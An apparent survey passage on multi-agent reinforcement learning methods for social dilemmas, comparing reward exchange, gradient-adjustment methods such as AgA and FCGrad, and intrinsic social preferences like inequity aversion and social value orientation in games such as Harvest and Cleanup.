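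Sharing equally with everyone also makes agents give away more reward than necessary when each one's cooperation affects only some co-players. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next. With equal sharing, the self-interest level falls with group size exactly as before. But each agent can keep 3/4 of its reward, in a ring of any size, if it gives the other quarter to the one co-player whose cooperation benefits it. Willis and colleagues call the highest level achievable with such targeted transfers the general self-interest level. Targeting doesn't raise the level when all agents affect each other equally.

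A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can find the smallest sufficient transfers in any matrix game. Its unknowns are the fractions that each agent gives to each other agent. It maximises the smallest fraction that any agent keeps, while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting, whatever its co-players choose. In one irregular three-player game, this raised the share kept from 0.364 to 0.487. Each extra agent roughly doubles the number of constraints and, in tests, about tripled the solving time, which rose from 0.02 seconds for 8 agents to 86 seconds for 17.

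Minimal transfers need not be fair. Willis and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's payoffs are three times the other's. Their program makes cooperation dominant but leaves the two players with equal rewards. The richer player might reasonably object, because it has to give away more than the poorer one needs as an incentive. If it kept the surplus, it would be tempted to defect again.

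### Estimating the level in Harvest and Cleanup

In games like Harvest, researchers have to estimate the self-interest level by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train one agent alone, then add agents one at a time until there are seven. Each keeps all of its own reward.
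2. Lower s in steps and continue training the same agents at each step.
3. Compare the collective returns, and take the largest s whose return is not statistically worse than the best one.

They deliberately started from selfish policies. If agents that have already learned to be selfish switch to cooperation when s falls, cooperation is probably the only behaviour that learning settles on at that value of s.

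In Harvest, groups of two to four agents maintained the apples without sharing rewards, but groups of five to seven destroyed them. When more agents use the orchard, an agent that eats too much bears a smaller part of the damage. With seven agents, the mean collective return was 295 when each agent kept a share s = 0.33 of its own reward and 540 when s = 0.29, so the self-interest level lies between these values. A common reward corresponds to s = 0.14, so agents could keep about twice as much of their own reward as under full sharing.

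For Cleanup, the estimate was 0.25 to 0.29. The difference from Harvest is uncertain because Willis and colleagues ran only five random seeds and treated a return as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. At s = 0.29 in Cleanup, the p-value was 0.06, so the more usual cut-off of 0.05 would have given the same range as in Harvest.

In one recording of Cleanup from before the agents shared rewards, three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. All of its reward came from its share of what the others earned by harvesting.

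A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a larger reward that everyone shares, and eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Sharing rewards didn't improve the collective return. Even a selfish agent does better eating green mushrooms, because its co-players later eat the new ones and it gets a share of the reward. Agents discovered this when they trained with a growing number of co-players, but those that trained in a full group from the start never did and ate mostly red mushrooms.

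So a group's failure to cooperate doesn't prove that its members' interests conflict. They may just not have learned what is good for them.

### Why sharing everything can backfire

Sharing rewards fully gives the agents a common reward, which removes the conflict between their objectives but can make learning harder, for two reasons.

The first problem is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. When seven agents share a common reward, an agent gets 1/7 for an apple it picks and 1/7 for any apple that a co-player picks at the same moment. Its own contribution is only a small part of a signal that also varies with what the other six agents collect. The second problem is the lazy agent, which learns to do little because it receives the same reward as its hard-working co-players. In principle, idling reduces its reward by a seventh of whatever it would have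 contributed, but this loss may be too small to notice.

Guo and colleagues tested partial sharing in the SocialJax environments. They describe the amount of sharing by a ratio, which is how much an agent gains when a co-player receives a reward, divided by how much it gains when it receives the same reward itself. The ratio is 0 with individual rewards and 1 with a common reward. It is not the share kept. In a group of n agents, the share kept is

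s = 1 / (1 + ratio × (n − 1)).

With two agents, ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 mean that each agent keeps 4/5, 2/3 and 4/7 of its reward, respectively. With five agents, a ratio of 0.5 means that each keeps a third. The table shows the mean returns for six of the nine environments.

| Environment | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
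| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Cleanup, a ratio of 0.5 produced nearly twice the return of a common reward. The results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation at 0.5 was 340), but the gap is still large. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward helped agents learn which actions led to reward, though they didn't test this directly.

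Harvest: Open showed the opposite pattern. A ratio of 0.25 achieved almost nothing, and the return kept rising up to full sharing. Less sharing was enough in Harvest: Closed, where the apples grow in two rooms that agents can defend. In Gift Refinement, where agents can give tokens to others who turn them into something more valuable, agents also did best with a common reward. In Coop Mining, where agents mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, the smallest amount of sharing tested worked about as well as any other.

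These results agree with the estimates from Melting Pot for Cleanup but not for Harvest. In the same units, the levels that Willis and colleagues found correspond to ratios of about 0.5 in Cleanup and 0.4 in Harvest, but in the open version of Harvest a ratio of 0.5 still gave returns well below the best. The maps and training differ, since Willis and colleagues lowered s gradually with experienced agents. The level measured in a complex game therefore depends partly on the learners. The Mushrooms row may be another example, since sharing raised returns there by almost 80%, while better-trained selfish agents needed no sharing in a closely related game.

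*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) makes comparisons of this kind easier to run by providing 20 environments in which researchers can hold the payoffs fixed and train the same algorithms on private, partly merged or fully cooperative rewards.

### D3C: learning how much to share

Reward exchange does not specify who sets s. In D3C, the method for which Gemp and colleagues defined the price of anarchy discussed above, each agent learns, without a central coordinator, how to divide its losses among the group.

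Computing the true price of anarchy would require finding every equilibrium, which is infeasible in a large game. Gemp and colleagues instead consider only the step from the agents' current policies to their policies after the next update, and derive an upper bound on the price of anarchy over that step that each agent can estimate for itself. An agent's estimate goes up if its loss is rising, or if it could still reduce its loss sharply by changing its own policy.

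In reinforcement learning, where an agent can't calculate these slopes for its co-players, the procedure is simpler:

1. Each agent starts out keeping its entire loss.
2. It makes a small random change to the way it divides its loss, and sticks with it for a random number of training steps.
3. If its loss increased during this trial, it moves the division in the opposite direction. Otherwise it changes nothing.

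Gemp and colleagues penalize agents for moving far from pure self-interest. They note that their rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, applied to whether an agent's losses are improving. They report better outcomes for individuals and the group in several social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a traffic network where adding a road slows everyone down.

D3C guarantees only that the total reward stays the same. It aims to achieve three other properties approximately: reaching the best outcome, being worth joining for every participant, and leaving nobody with a reason to deviate. Under the Myerson–Satterthwaite impossibility theorem, no mechanism can always satisfy all four.

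Willis and colleagues object that the penalty on sharing may keep agents from reaching the best outcome, and note that in the more complex games D3C's returns fell below those of the best cooperative policies. They add that a low price of anarchy doesn't ensure coordination. Suppose two agents each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Both ways of matching are optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1 if we ignore equilibria in which agents choose at random, but the agents can still fail to match.

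### Changing the update instead of the reward

Another approach leaves rewards alone and changes how agents learn from them. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a "differentiable mixed-motive game". Each agent has a policy with adjustable parameters, such as neural network weights, and a loss, which is the negative of its return. The losses are smooth functions of all the agents' parameters, so one can calculate their slopes and curvature.

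Each agent's next update can follow two gradients, which may point in different directions. The individual gradient, ξ, shows how an agent's parameters affect its own loss. The collective gradient, ξ_c, shows how they affect the sum of all losses. Following only ξ is naive learning, while following only ξ_c is training on a common reward, which may leave some agents worse off along the way.

Li and colleagues combine the two in a method called Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). One update works like this:

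1. Calculate ξ_c and ξ.
2. Calculate H_c·ξ_c, where H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. This vector shows in which direction the collective slope gets steeper. An efficient shortcut avoids computing the whole matrix.
3. Form the adjusted gradient, ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c·ξ_c).
4. Choose the sign of λ such that λ · ⟨ξ_c, H_c·ξ_c⟩ · (⟨ξ, H_c·ξ_c⟩ + ‖H_c·ξ_c‖²) ≥ 0, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖ ‖ the length of a vector.
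5. Move every agent's parameters a small step against the adjusted gradient.

The sign rule matters near points where the slope of the collective loss is zero. Some of these points are stable, like the bottom of a valley, and others are unstable, like the top of a hill. Li and colleagues prove that with the right sign, the adjustment turns the update towards nearby stable points and away from unstable ones.

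In the running example, the choice of λ determines whether the agents learn to cooperate. If an agent cooperates with probability p, raising p increases that agent's loss at a rate of 1 and reduces the pair's total loss at a rate of 2. The collective loss is linear, so H_c·ξ_c is zero and the adjusted gradient is −2 + λ. With λ = 1, the agents learn to cooperate. With λ = 100, the default value in Li and colleagues' work, they learn to defect, and the sign rule doesn't prevent this because its left-hand side is zero for any λ.

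The outcome changes if the agents adjust the log-odds of cooperating, as neural networks usually do. For two agents that cooperate with the same probability, other than one half, the rule now requires a negative λ. The agents do learn to cooperate, but the update works against each agent's own interest as well as favouring the group's. This fits poorly with the aim of taking individual interests into account, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that they focus mainly on the collective objective.

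### How well AgA worked

In a two-player public goods game with a maximum total payoff of 3, AgA reached 2.90, compared with 2.81 for training on the collective loss and 2.32 for naive learning. AgA needed fewer steps than the other methods, but each step took more than twice as long, so training on the collective loss was slightly faster overall (910 milliseconds against 1,035).

In five-agent Cleanup, AgA's collective return was about 56% higher than the next best method's, and AgA also came first in Harvest. Each game was run with three random seeds. Rewards were also more equal under AgA, partly because its collective loss in these two games included a term for equal distribution.

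The largest test was Selfish-MMM2, which Li and colleagues adapted from a battle in the computer game StarCraft II. Ten agents controlling three types of unit fight eleven enemies. In the usual version, all agents share one reward. In Selfish-MMM2, each agent is rewarded for the damage it does itself and penalised if it is eliminated, so it may put chasing targets or staying safe ahead of winning the battle. AgA won 92.64% of battles against the game's built-in opponent. Li and colleagues report that this was 23.61 percent higher than the result of the next best method, which adds part of the group's reward to each agent's own.

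This is good evidence that AgA can work with more agents and more complicated actions than in Cleanup, but weaker evidence that it reconciled individual and collective objectives. A win rate measures only the team's success and would be the same even if the team routinely sacrificed some units. The naive learners also used a different training algorithm from the other methods, so their lower score can't be attributed to selfish rewards alone.

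### Resolving conflicts fairly

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, address the sacrifice problem directly. Their method, FCGrad, compares an agent's own expected return with the group's average, and uses the comparison to decide which gradient has priority. Here both gradients point towards higher returns:

1. Calculate the individual gradient g_ind and the collective gradient g_col.
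2. If their inner product is zero or positive, they don't conflict. Follow a weighted average of the two.
3. If it is negative and the agent's return is no higher than the average, follow g_ind, but first remove the part that would harm the group: g_ind − (⟨g_ind, g_col⟩/‖g_col‖²) · g_col.
4. If it is negative and the agent's return is above the average, follow g_col after removing the part that would harm the agent, by the same formula with the roles exchanged.

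An agent thus improves its own return when it is behind the average and the group's return when it is ahead, in each case without hurting the other. Kim and Sycara prove that small enough updates never lower either objective. They also give a theorem that the gap between an agent's return and the average shrinks to zero, provided that conflicts between the gradients keep recurring.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule leaves agents stuck. Cooperating more always lowers the agent's own return by 1 and raises the average, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and removing the harmful part of either one leaves nothing. If one agent starts by cooperating 90% of the time and the other 10%, both stay there, and the gap between their returns never closes even though the conflict recurs at every step. The second theorem must therefore also require that the gradients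 aren't exactly opposed. They would rarely be exactly opposed in a game with many different situations, because an agent can usually find some change that improves one objective without hurting the other.

Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in SocialJax games modified to include built-in inequality. In Unfair Coins, a green and a red agent each earn 1 for any coin they take, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2. Since 15 out of 16 coins are green, the combined reward is highest when the green agent takes nearly all the coins. In four-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest, two agents start near the apples and two start far away. The table lists the Gini coefficient of the returns, where 0 means perfect equality.

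| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Collective reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Weighted average of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad also kept the average return in Cleanup close to that of collective training, while the worst-off agent did much better. Under collective training, one agent had taken most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. But much of the gain in equality came from the simple weighted average, whose weight Kim and Sycara set separately for each game.

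AgA failed to learn well in Kim and Sycara's version of Cleanup, although it had performed best in Li and colleagues' experiments. Kim and Sycara used four agents instead of five, fixed the agents' starting positions, and rebuilt AgA on their own architecture. Without a comparison in the same setting, it's hard to say which difference mattered.

Whether reward exchange is fair depends on whether the transfers are real payments or only a signal during training. Kim and Sycara count only rewards from the environment, so an agent that cleans full-time and picks no apples earns nothing by their count. Real payments would compensate that agent for cleaning, but if the transfers are only a training signal, it has been trained to clean without compensation.

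### Does all this require a designer in control?

These methods can be criticized for assuming away the problem, since agents are hardly self-interested if one designer can set all their rewards or rewrite all their update rules. This is not a drawback when one company trains an entire fleet of warehouse robots and only needs to know which training signal works best, but it is a serious one when the agents belong to different owners.

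The objection applies most strongly to the gradient methods. AgA calculates a collective gradient across all agents during training. FCGrad lets each agent train separately, but the agents must still report their rewards to one another and follow its rule. Neither method changes the payoffs, so if two agents have learned to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 3 each, an owner who switches one back to naive learning will soon see it earn 4. D3C needs no central authority, but it also relies on every agent to run the procedure and pass on its share.

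With reward exchange, the agents can remain selfish as long as something enforces the transfers. At s = 0.7, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2.8 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, so its owner has no reason to reprogram it to defect. The designer then needs only a binding agreement, which Willis and colleagues suggest courts or self-executing code could enforce. The agreement also requires a common currency, because an agent can't usefully share a reward that exists only as a number in its own training program.

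In the running example, self-interested owners should sign a transfer agreement, since it raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3. Even a one-sided commitment can help both agents. If one agent promises 40% of its reward and the other promises nothing, the first still defects but the second now cooperates, and they receive 2.4 and 1.6. Both do better than under mutual defection, though their total is only 4, compared with 6 when both cooperate. In Chicken, however, an owner who expects the other side to give way can earn the temptation payoff without sharing anything. Willis and colleagues concede that for such games, no transfer agreement is rational under every belief about what the other player will do.

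## Can agents be given preferences that lead them to cooperate?

Reward exchange works among selfish agents only if something enforces the transfers. A designer can instead change what each agent learns to maximize by adding an intrinsic reward, a term in the agent's learning signal that neither the environment nor a co-player provides.

Most of these terms come from research on people. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrow a distinction from the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. The "given matrix" of a game holds the payoffs set by its rules. The "effective matrix" holds the values a player gives the same outcomes after its social preferences have raised some and lowered others. Players act on the effective matrix, which a designer can set by giving agents an intrinsic reward.

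### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed one such transformation in 1999. In their model, a player dislikes earning less than others and also dislikes earning more. With N players and payoffs r, player i has the utility

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over the co-players j. The weight α applies when the player is behind and β when it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues, who brought the model into reinforcement learning, call the two terms simple models of envy and guilt. As with greed and fear, the names refer only to numbers.

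In the running example, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 4 while the co-player gets 0. It is ahead by 4, so its utility is 4 − 4β. Mutual cooperation gives equal payoffs and a utility of 3. Guilt therefore removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator if β is above 1/4.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how large β is. Two defectors earn 1 each, so neither penalty applies. If one of them switches to cooperation, it earns 0 and its co-player earns 4. The switching agent is now behind, so the guilt penalty doesn't apply, and envy reduces its utility to −4α. This is never above the 1 it would get by defecting, so neither agent has a reason to switch first. Envy also increases the fear motive from 1 to 1 + 4α.

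Guilt thus turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt. With β = 1/2 and no envy, cooperating is the better choice if the co-player cooperates with probability above 1/2. Adding envy with α = 1 raises this threshold to 5/6, so naive learners that start by choosing at random would still end up defecting.

In larger groups, guilt also depends on how many others cooperate. In the five-agent version of the example, without envy, a lone defector earns 4 and each cooperator 2.25, so guilt deters defection if β is above 0.57. If one of the four co-players always defects, β must be above 0.76, and if two do, it must be above 1.14, because a defecting agent is then ahead of fewer co-players.

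### Extending the comparison over time

Agents in a game like Cleanup collect apples at different moments. If they compared the rewards of single steps, each would be ahead whenever it ate and behind whenever someone else did. Hughes and colleagues instead compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade over time:

e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t).

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. The smoothed rewards replace the payoffs in the two penalty terms, while the agent's own reward stays as it was. Every agent sees everyone's smoothed reward at every step.

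An apple now counts over many steps, so a small weight can have a large effect. If γλ were 0.95, one apple would contribute 1 to the total at the first step, 0.95 at the next, about 0.90 at the one after, and so on, which sums to 20. An agent that eats one apple while its co-players eat none would incur a total penalty of 20β, which cancels the apple's reward when β = 0.05. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with β = 0.05 and α = 5.

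### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The experiments used groups of five agents in both games. In Cleanup, where ordinary learners had failed, groups of guilty agents found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned the river, and the collective return was high. Envy did not increase cooperation there.

The results in Harvest were the opposite. Giving all five agents guilt helped only a little, while envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined the others for overeating, which kept the apples growing, but the fines cancelled out a large part of the group's gain.

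Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly each signal indicates the right behaviour. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, who is ahead depends on the constantly changing arrangement of the apples, so guilt is an unreliable signal that an agent should harvest less.

They also argue that inequity aversion helps with credit assignment, because learners struggle to connect overeating with the damage it does later. Guilt penalizes an agent as soon as it eats the apple, and an envious co-player fines it soon after. To test this, they delayed the intrinsic reward. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest.

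The test shows that timing matters, as it must if the explanation is right. But the test is less decisive than it looks, because agents learn poorly from late penalties, whatever the behaviour. The same result would follow if the penalties worked simply by making selfish policies less rewarding, as they do in the matrix game, where nothing is delayed.

Newer experiments show that the outcome depends heavily on the weights. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse agents with a more recent algorithm. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, the collective return ended at −1,935 because the agents nearly stopped eating or fined one another. In Cleanup with a strong guilt weight, they harvested nothing. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too, and the easiest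 way to avoid the guilt penalty is not to eat.

### Social value orientation

McKee and colleagues use a more general preference, called social value orientation. It describes a division of reward by an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the co-players / own reward),

and gives each agent a target angle θ*. The agent maximizes

own reward − w · |θ* − θ|,

where w is a weight. A target of 0° means that the agent wants all the reward for itself, 45° means that it wants an equal division, and 90° means that it wants everything to go to the others.

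In the running example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both have an angle of 45°, because the angle depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. The intrinsic term is therefore the same whether the agents get 3 each or 1 each. An agent with a target of 45° will cooperate with a cooperator if w is above 4/π (about 1.27, with angles in radians), but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. With a target of 90° and the same weight, cooperation is dominant.

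Other work, such as the SocialJax experiments on partial sharing, uses the angle more simply, by having the agent maximize cos θ* times its own reward plus sin θ* times the co-players' average. In the running example, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy once tan θ* exceeds 1/3 (θ* above about 18°), the same ratio as under reward exchange.

### Do mixed populations do better?

Most earlier experiments gave all agents the same preferences. McKee and colleagues compared these uniform populations with mixed ones in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, chosen at random, played in each episode. For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations and 80 mixed ones, drawing the targets in a mixed population from a normal distribution. The table gives the mean collective return, with equality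 in brackets (1 means equal rewards).

| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Uniform altruists earned a lot but shared it very unequally. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but someone had to eat them, so a few agents specialized in taking the reward, against their own preferences, while most worked for the group. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° mostly avoided this split, and in Cleanup they also earned more than three times as much.

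McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, though their results make a stronger case for a high but not extreme angle. Averaged over all populations, the median agent's return was 27.8 in mixed HarvestPatch populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. However, McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in average angle as well as spread. At 45°, where both kinds exist, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread was associated with slightly higher median returns only in HarvestPatch, and only when the mean angle was high.

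The preferences did affect behaviour in sensible ways. In one successful population per game, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and went to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out.

### Would an owner deploy such an agent?

In these two populations, the co-players of agents with higher targets also tended to get more of the reward. An owner who cares only about its own agent's apples would choose a low target, and if every owner does so, the group gets the result in the first row of the table.

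If two owners each choose between an altruistic agent, which always cooperates, and a selfish one, which always defects, they face the same Prisoner's Dilemma that the altruistic preference was supposed to solve.

An owner loses less from an agent's guilt than from its altruism. A guilty agent still defects against a known defector, so it gets 1 instead of 0, and it gives up only the extra 1 from exploiting a cooperator. However, Hughes and colleagues observed sacrifices that no selfish owner would accept. In one small game, an agent with all the apples could press a button to send those it had not yet eaten to its co-player. Guilty agents pressed it, though doing so could only reduce their own reward. In another game, envious agents destroyed a richer co-player's apples without gaining anything.

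Preferences of this kind suit someone who designs the whole group. In *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024) distinguish this planner's problem of raising everyone's total return from the participant's problem of how one agent should play against co-players it doesn't control. The objection matters less to Hughes and colleagues, because they mainly want to explain how people cooperate, and people don't have owners who choose their preferences. But they concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required nearly every agent to have guilt.

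### Rewarding influence over others

An intrinsic reward need not refer to anyone's earnings. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for affecting what its co-players do. The agent works this out by comparing what happened with what might have happened:

1. It learns a model that predicts each co-player's next action from the situation and from the agent's own action.
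2. After acting, it uses the model to predict the co-player's action probabilities.
3. It makes the same prediction for every action it could have taken, and averages these, weighting each by how likely it was to take that action.
4. Its influence is the distance between the two predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), added up over the co-players.

Measuring an agent's influence on its co-players requires knowing their actions but not their rewards. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time and its co-player copies the agent's last move. The co-player's next move is certain given the agent's actual move, but the prediction is 50:50 when averaged over the moves the agent could have made, so the influence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the co-player always defects, the influence is 0.

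The agent earns the same influence reward, 0.69, whether it cooperates or defects, and it would earn as much if its co-player did the opposite of its last move. If it always cooperates, it earns no influence reward, because the two predictions are the same. The reward therefore does not favor cooperation itself, and any benefit depends on what an agent must do to influence others in a particular game.

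Jaques and colleagues report that agents trained with the influence reward earned higher collective returns than strong baselines in sequential social dilemmas, where the baselines often learned nothing. In another experiment, they used the same reward to train agents to communicate. But in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that it barely raised the collective return in four-agent Cleanup and a two-agent coin game. Their Cleanup had a smaller map and no cleaning beam, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest the method is sensitive to the game.

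### Empathy: sharing more with helpful co-players

Kong and colleagues address exploitation with LASE, a method that lets each agent give away part of its reward and decide how much each co-player gets. A co-player's share depends on how much its action helped, compared with what the agent expected.

The agent learns a function Q that estimates its own return for every joint action. It also learns to guess what a co-player can see, and from this to predict what the co-player will do. The share for co-player j is then

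share = (Q for the actual actions − expected Q over j's possible actions) / ((N − 1) · (highest Q − lowest Q)),

where only j's action varies and the other agents' actions stay fixed. If the result is negative, j gets nothing.

In the one-shot running example, suppose that the agent expects its co-player to cooperate with probability q. The formula gives the co-player a share 1 − q of the agent's reward if it cooperates and nothing if it defects. The share therefore shrinks as cooperation becomes more predictable, and a co-player that is certain to cooperate gets none. If both agents cooperate with probability q and predict each other correctly, cooperating is better than defecting by 3 − 4q, so they should settle at q = 3/4. Each then keeps 3/4 of its reward when the other cooperates, which equals the self-interest level of this game.

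In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with milder payoffs, two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time. In Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but received the most gifts. Agents trained on the group's total had a higher collective return, but their equality was 0.496, compared with 0.802 for LASE agents after gifts. Predicting co-players' behaviour mattered little for cooperation. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with equal probabilities for all actions, returns changed only slightly, but agents gave away more (46% instead of 35% in Cleanup).

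The most telling experiment placed a single agent among three naive learners. An agent trained on the group's total reward did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while its selfish co-players ate the apples. A LASE agent raised the group's return by a similar amount, but it got one of the others to clean by giving it rewards, and picked apples itself. LASE also gave less to a scripted defector than to a scripted cooperator. This is good evidence that an agent can be generous without being exploited. However, the method requires a way to transfer rewards and co-players that learn from the rewards they are given.

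### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others' rewards with concern for equality. Their paper went online in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference header and its newest baseline dates from 2018. For two agents with non-negative rewards, the utility is

u = (a · own^ρ + (1 − a) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

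The number a sets how selfish the agent is. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ give more weight to whoever has less. The formula uses the returns each agent goes on to collect rather than past rewards, so an agent that cleans gets credit for apples that have not yet grown.

The table shows how the preferences described so far change the payoffs in the running example.

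| Preference | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Guilt, β = 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Target 45°, w = 2 | 3 | −1.57 | 2.43 | 1 |
| Target 90°, w = 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.57 |
| Altruism only, a = 0.3, ρ = 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Altruism and fairness, a = 0.3, ρ = 0.2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1 |

Cooperation is the dominant strategy only with the 90° target and with pure altruism. Preferences for equality remove greed but leave fear, because mutual defection gives both agents the same payoff. An agent with these preferences will defect against a defector, which also protects it from exploitation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the last row, which uses the values that Wei and colleagues chose for Cleanup.

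The main tests of the method used two agents. In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity aversion and none for agents trained on their own reward or on the group's average reward. The method's collective return was 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.18 for the group reward. The advantage was smaller with a normal beam, where both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for inequity aversion. The method also did best in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed.

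In Cleanup, making the agents' utility less selfish increased total cleaning, while giving them a stronger preference for fairness spread the same amount of cleaning more evenly. With extreme altruism, equality collapsed, much as it did among McKee and colleagues' altruists. Wei and colleagues note that their agents rarely punish free riders, and didn't test the agents with selfish partners.

### Seeing the co-players' rewards

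Several of these methods rely on information that agents with different owners would rarely have. Mohamed and colleagues point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

| Method | Needs co-players' rewards? | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Yes | Everyone's smoothed rewards |
| Social value orientation | Yes | The co-players' average reward |
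| Altruism and fairness | Yes | Everyone's later returns |
| Social influence | No | Co-players' actions |
| LASE | No | Co-players' actions and a way to give rewards |

Mohamed and colleagues tried to keep the social preferences without requiring agents to know their co-players' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies this model to its co-players' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It uses these estimates in an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion. In some versions, it also estimates the future reward it could expect in a co-player's position, so that it doesn't underestimate how well an agent is doing when that agent has just cleaned the river.

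In five-agent Cleanup, this look-ahead made inequity aversion work well without access to the true rewards. The agents shared both the apples and the cleaning about equally. Benevolent agents, which saw the true rewards and valued others' gains, collected 1,530 apples, but two of the five did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents collected only about 12% fewer apples. In the seven-agent version of Harvest, where the estimates were poor, the benevolent agents still had the highest collective return.

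The method still requires every agent to receive its co-players' observations and actions during training. It also depends on how much each agent can see. When agents saw only a 15-by-15 window, inequity aversion with the look-ahead failed, although the estimates of current rewards remained accurate. A benevolent preference still worked when Mohamed and colleagues used it to adjust the policy updates instead of the rewards.

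Estimating another agent's reward from one's own works best when both value the same things. One experiment tested this by making apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five Cleanup agents. The agents still cooperated, and the poorest one still did better than when agents had access to the true rewards. But no method, with or without that access, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

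## Can payments and binding contracts make cooperation worthwhile?

An owner may not want an agent that cares about others, but could well want one that pays them for help. In Cleanup, an agent that picks apples could give some of its reward to the agent that cleans the river, and both could end up with more. But a selfish agent pays only if paying is in its interest when the payment is due.

### Voluntary gifts

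In 2020, Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced gifting, which gives each agent extra actions that give reward to others. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what the recipients gain. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version in which giving is free up to a fixed budget per episode, and another in which rewards from the environment refill the budget.

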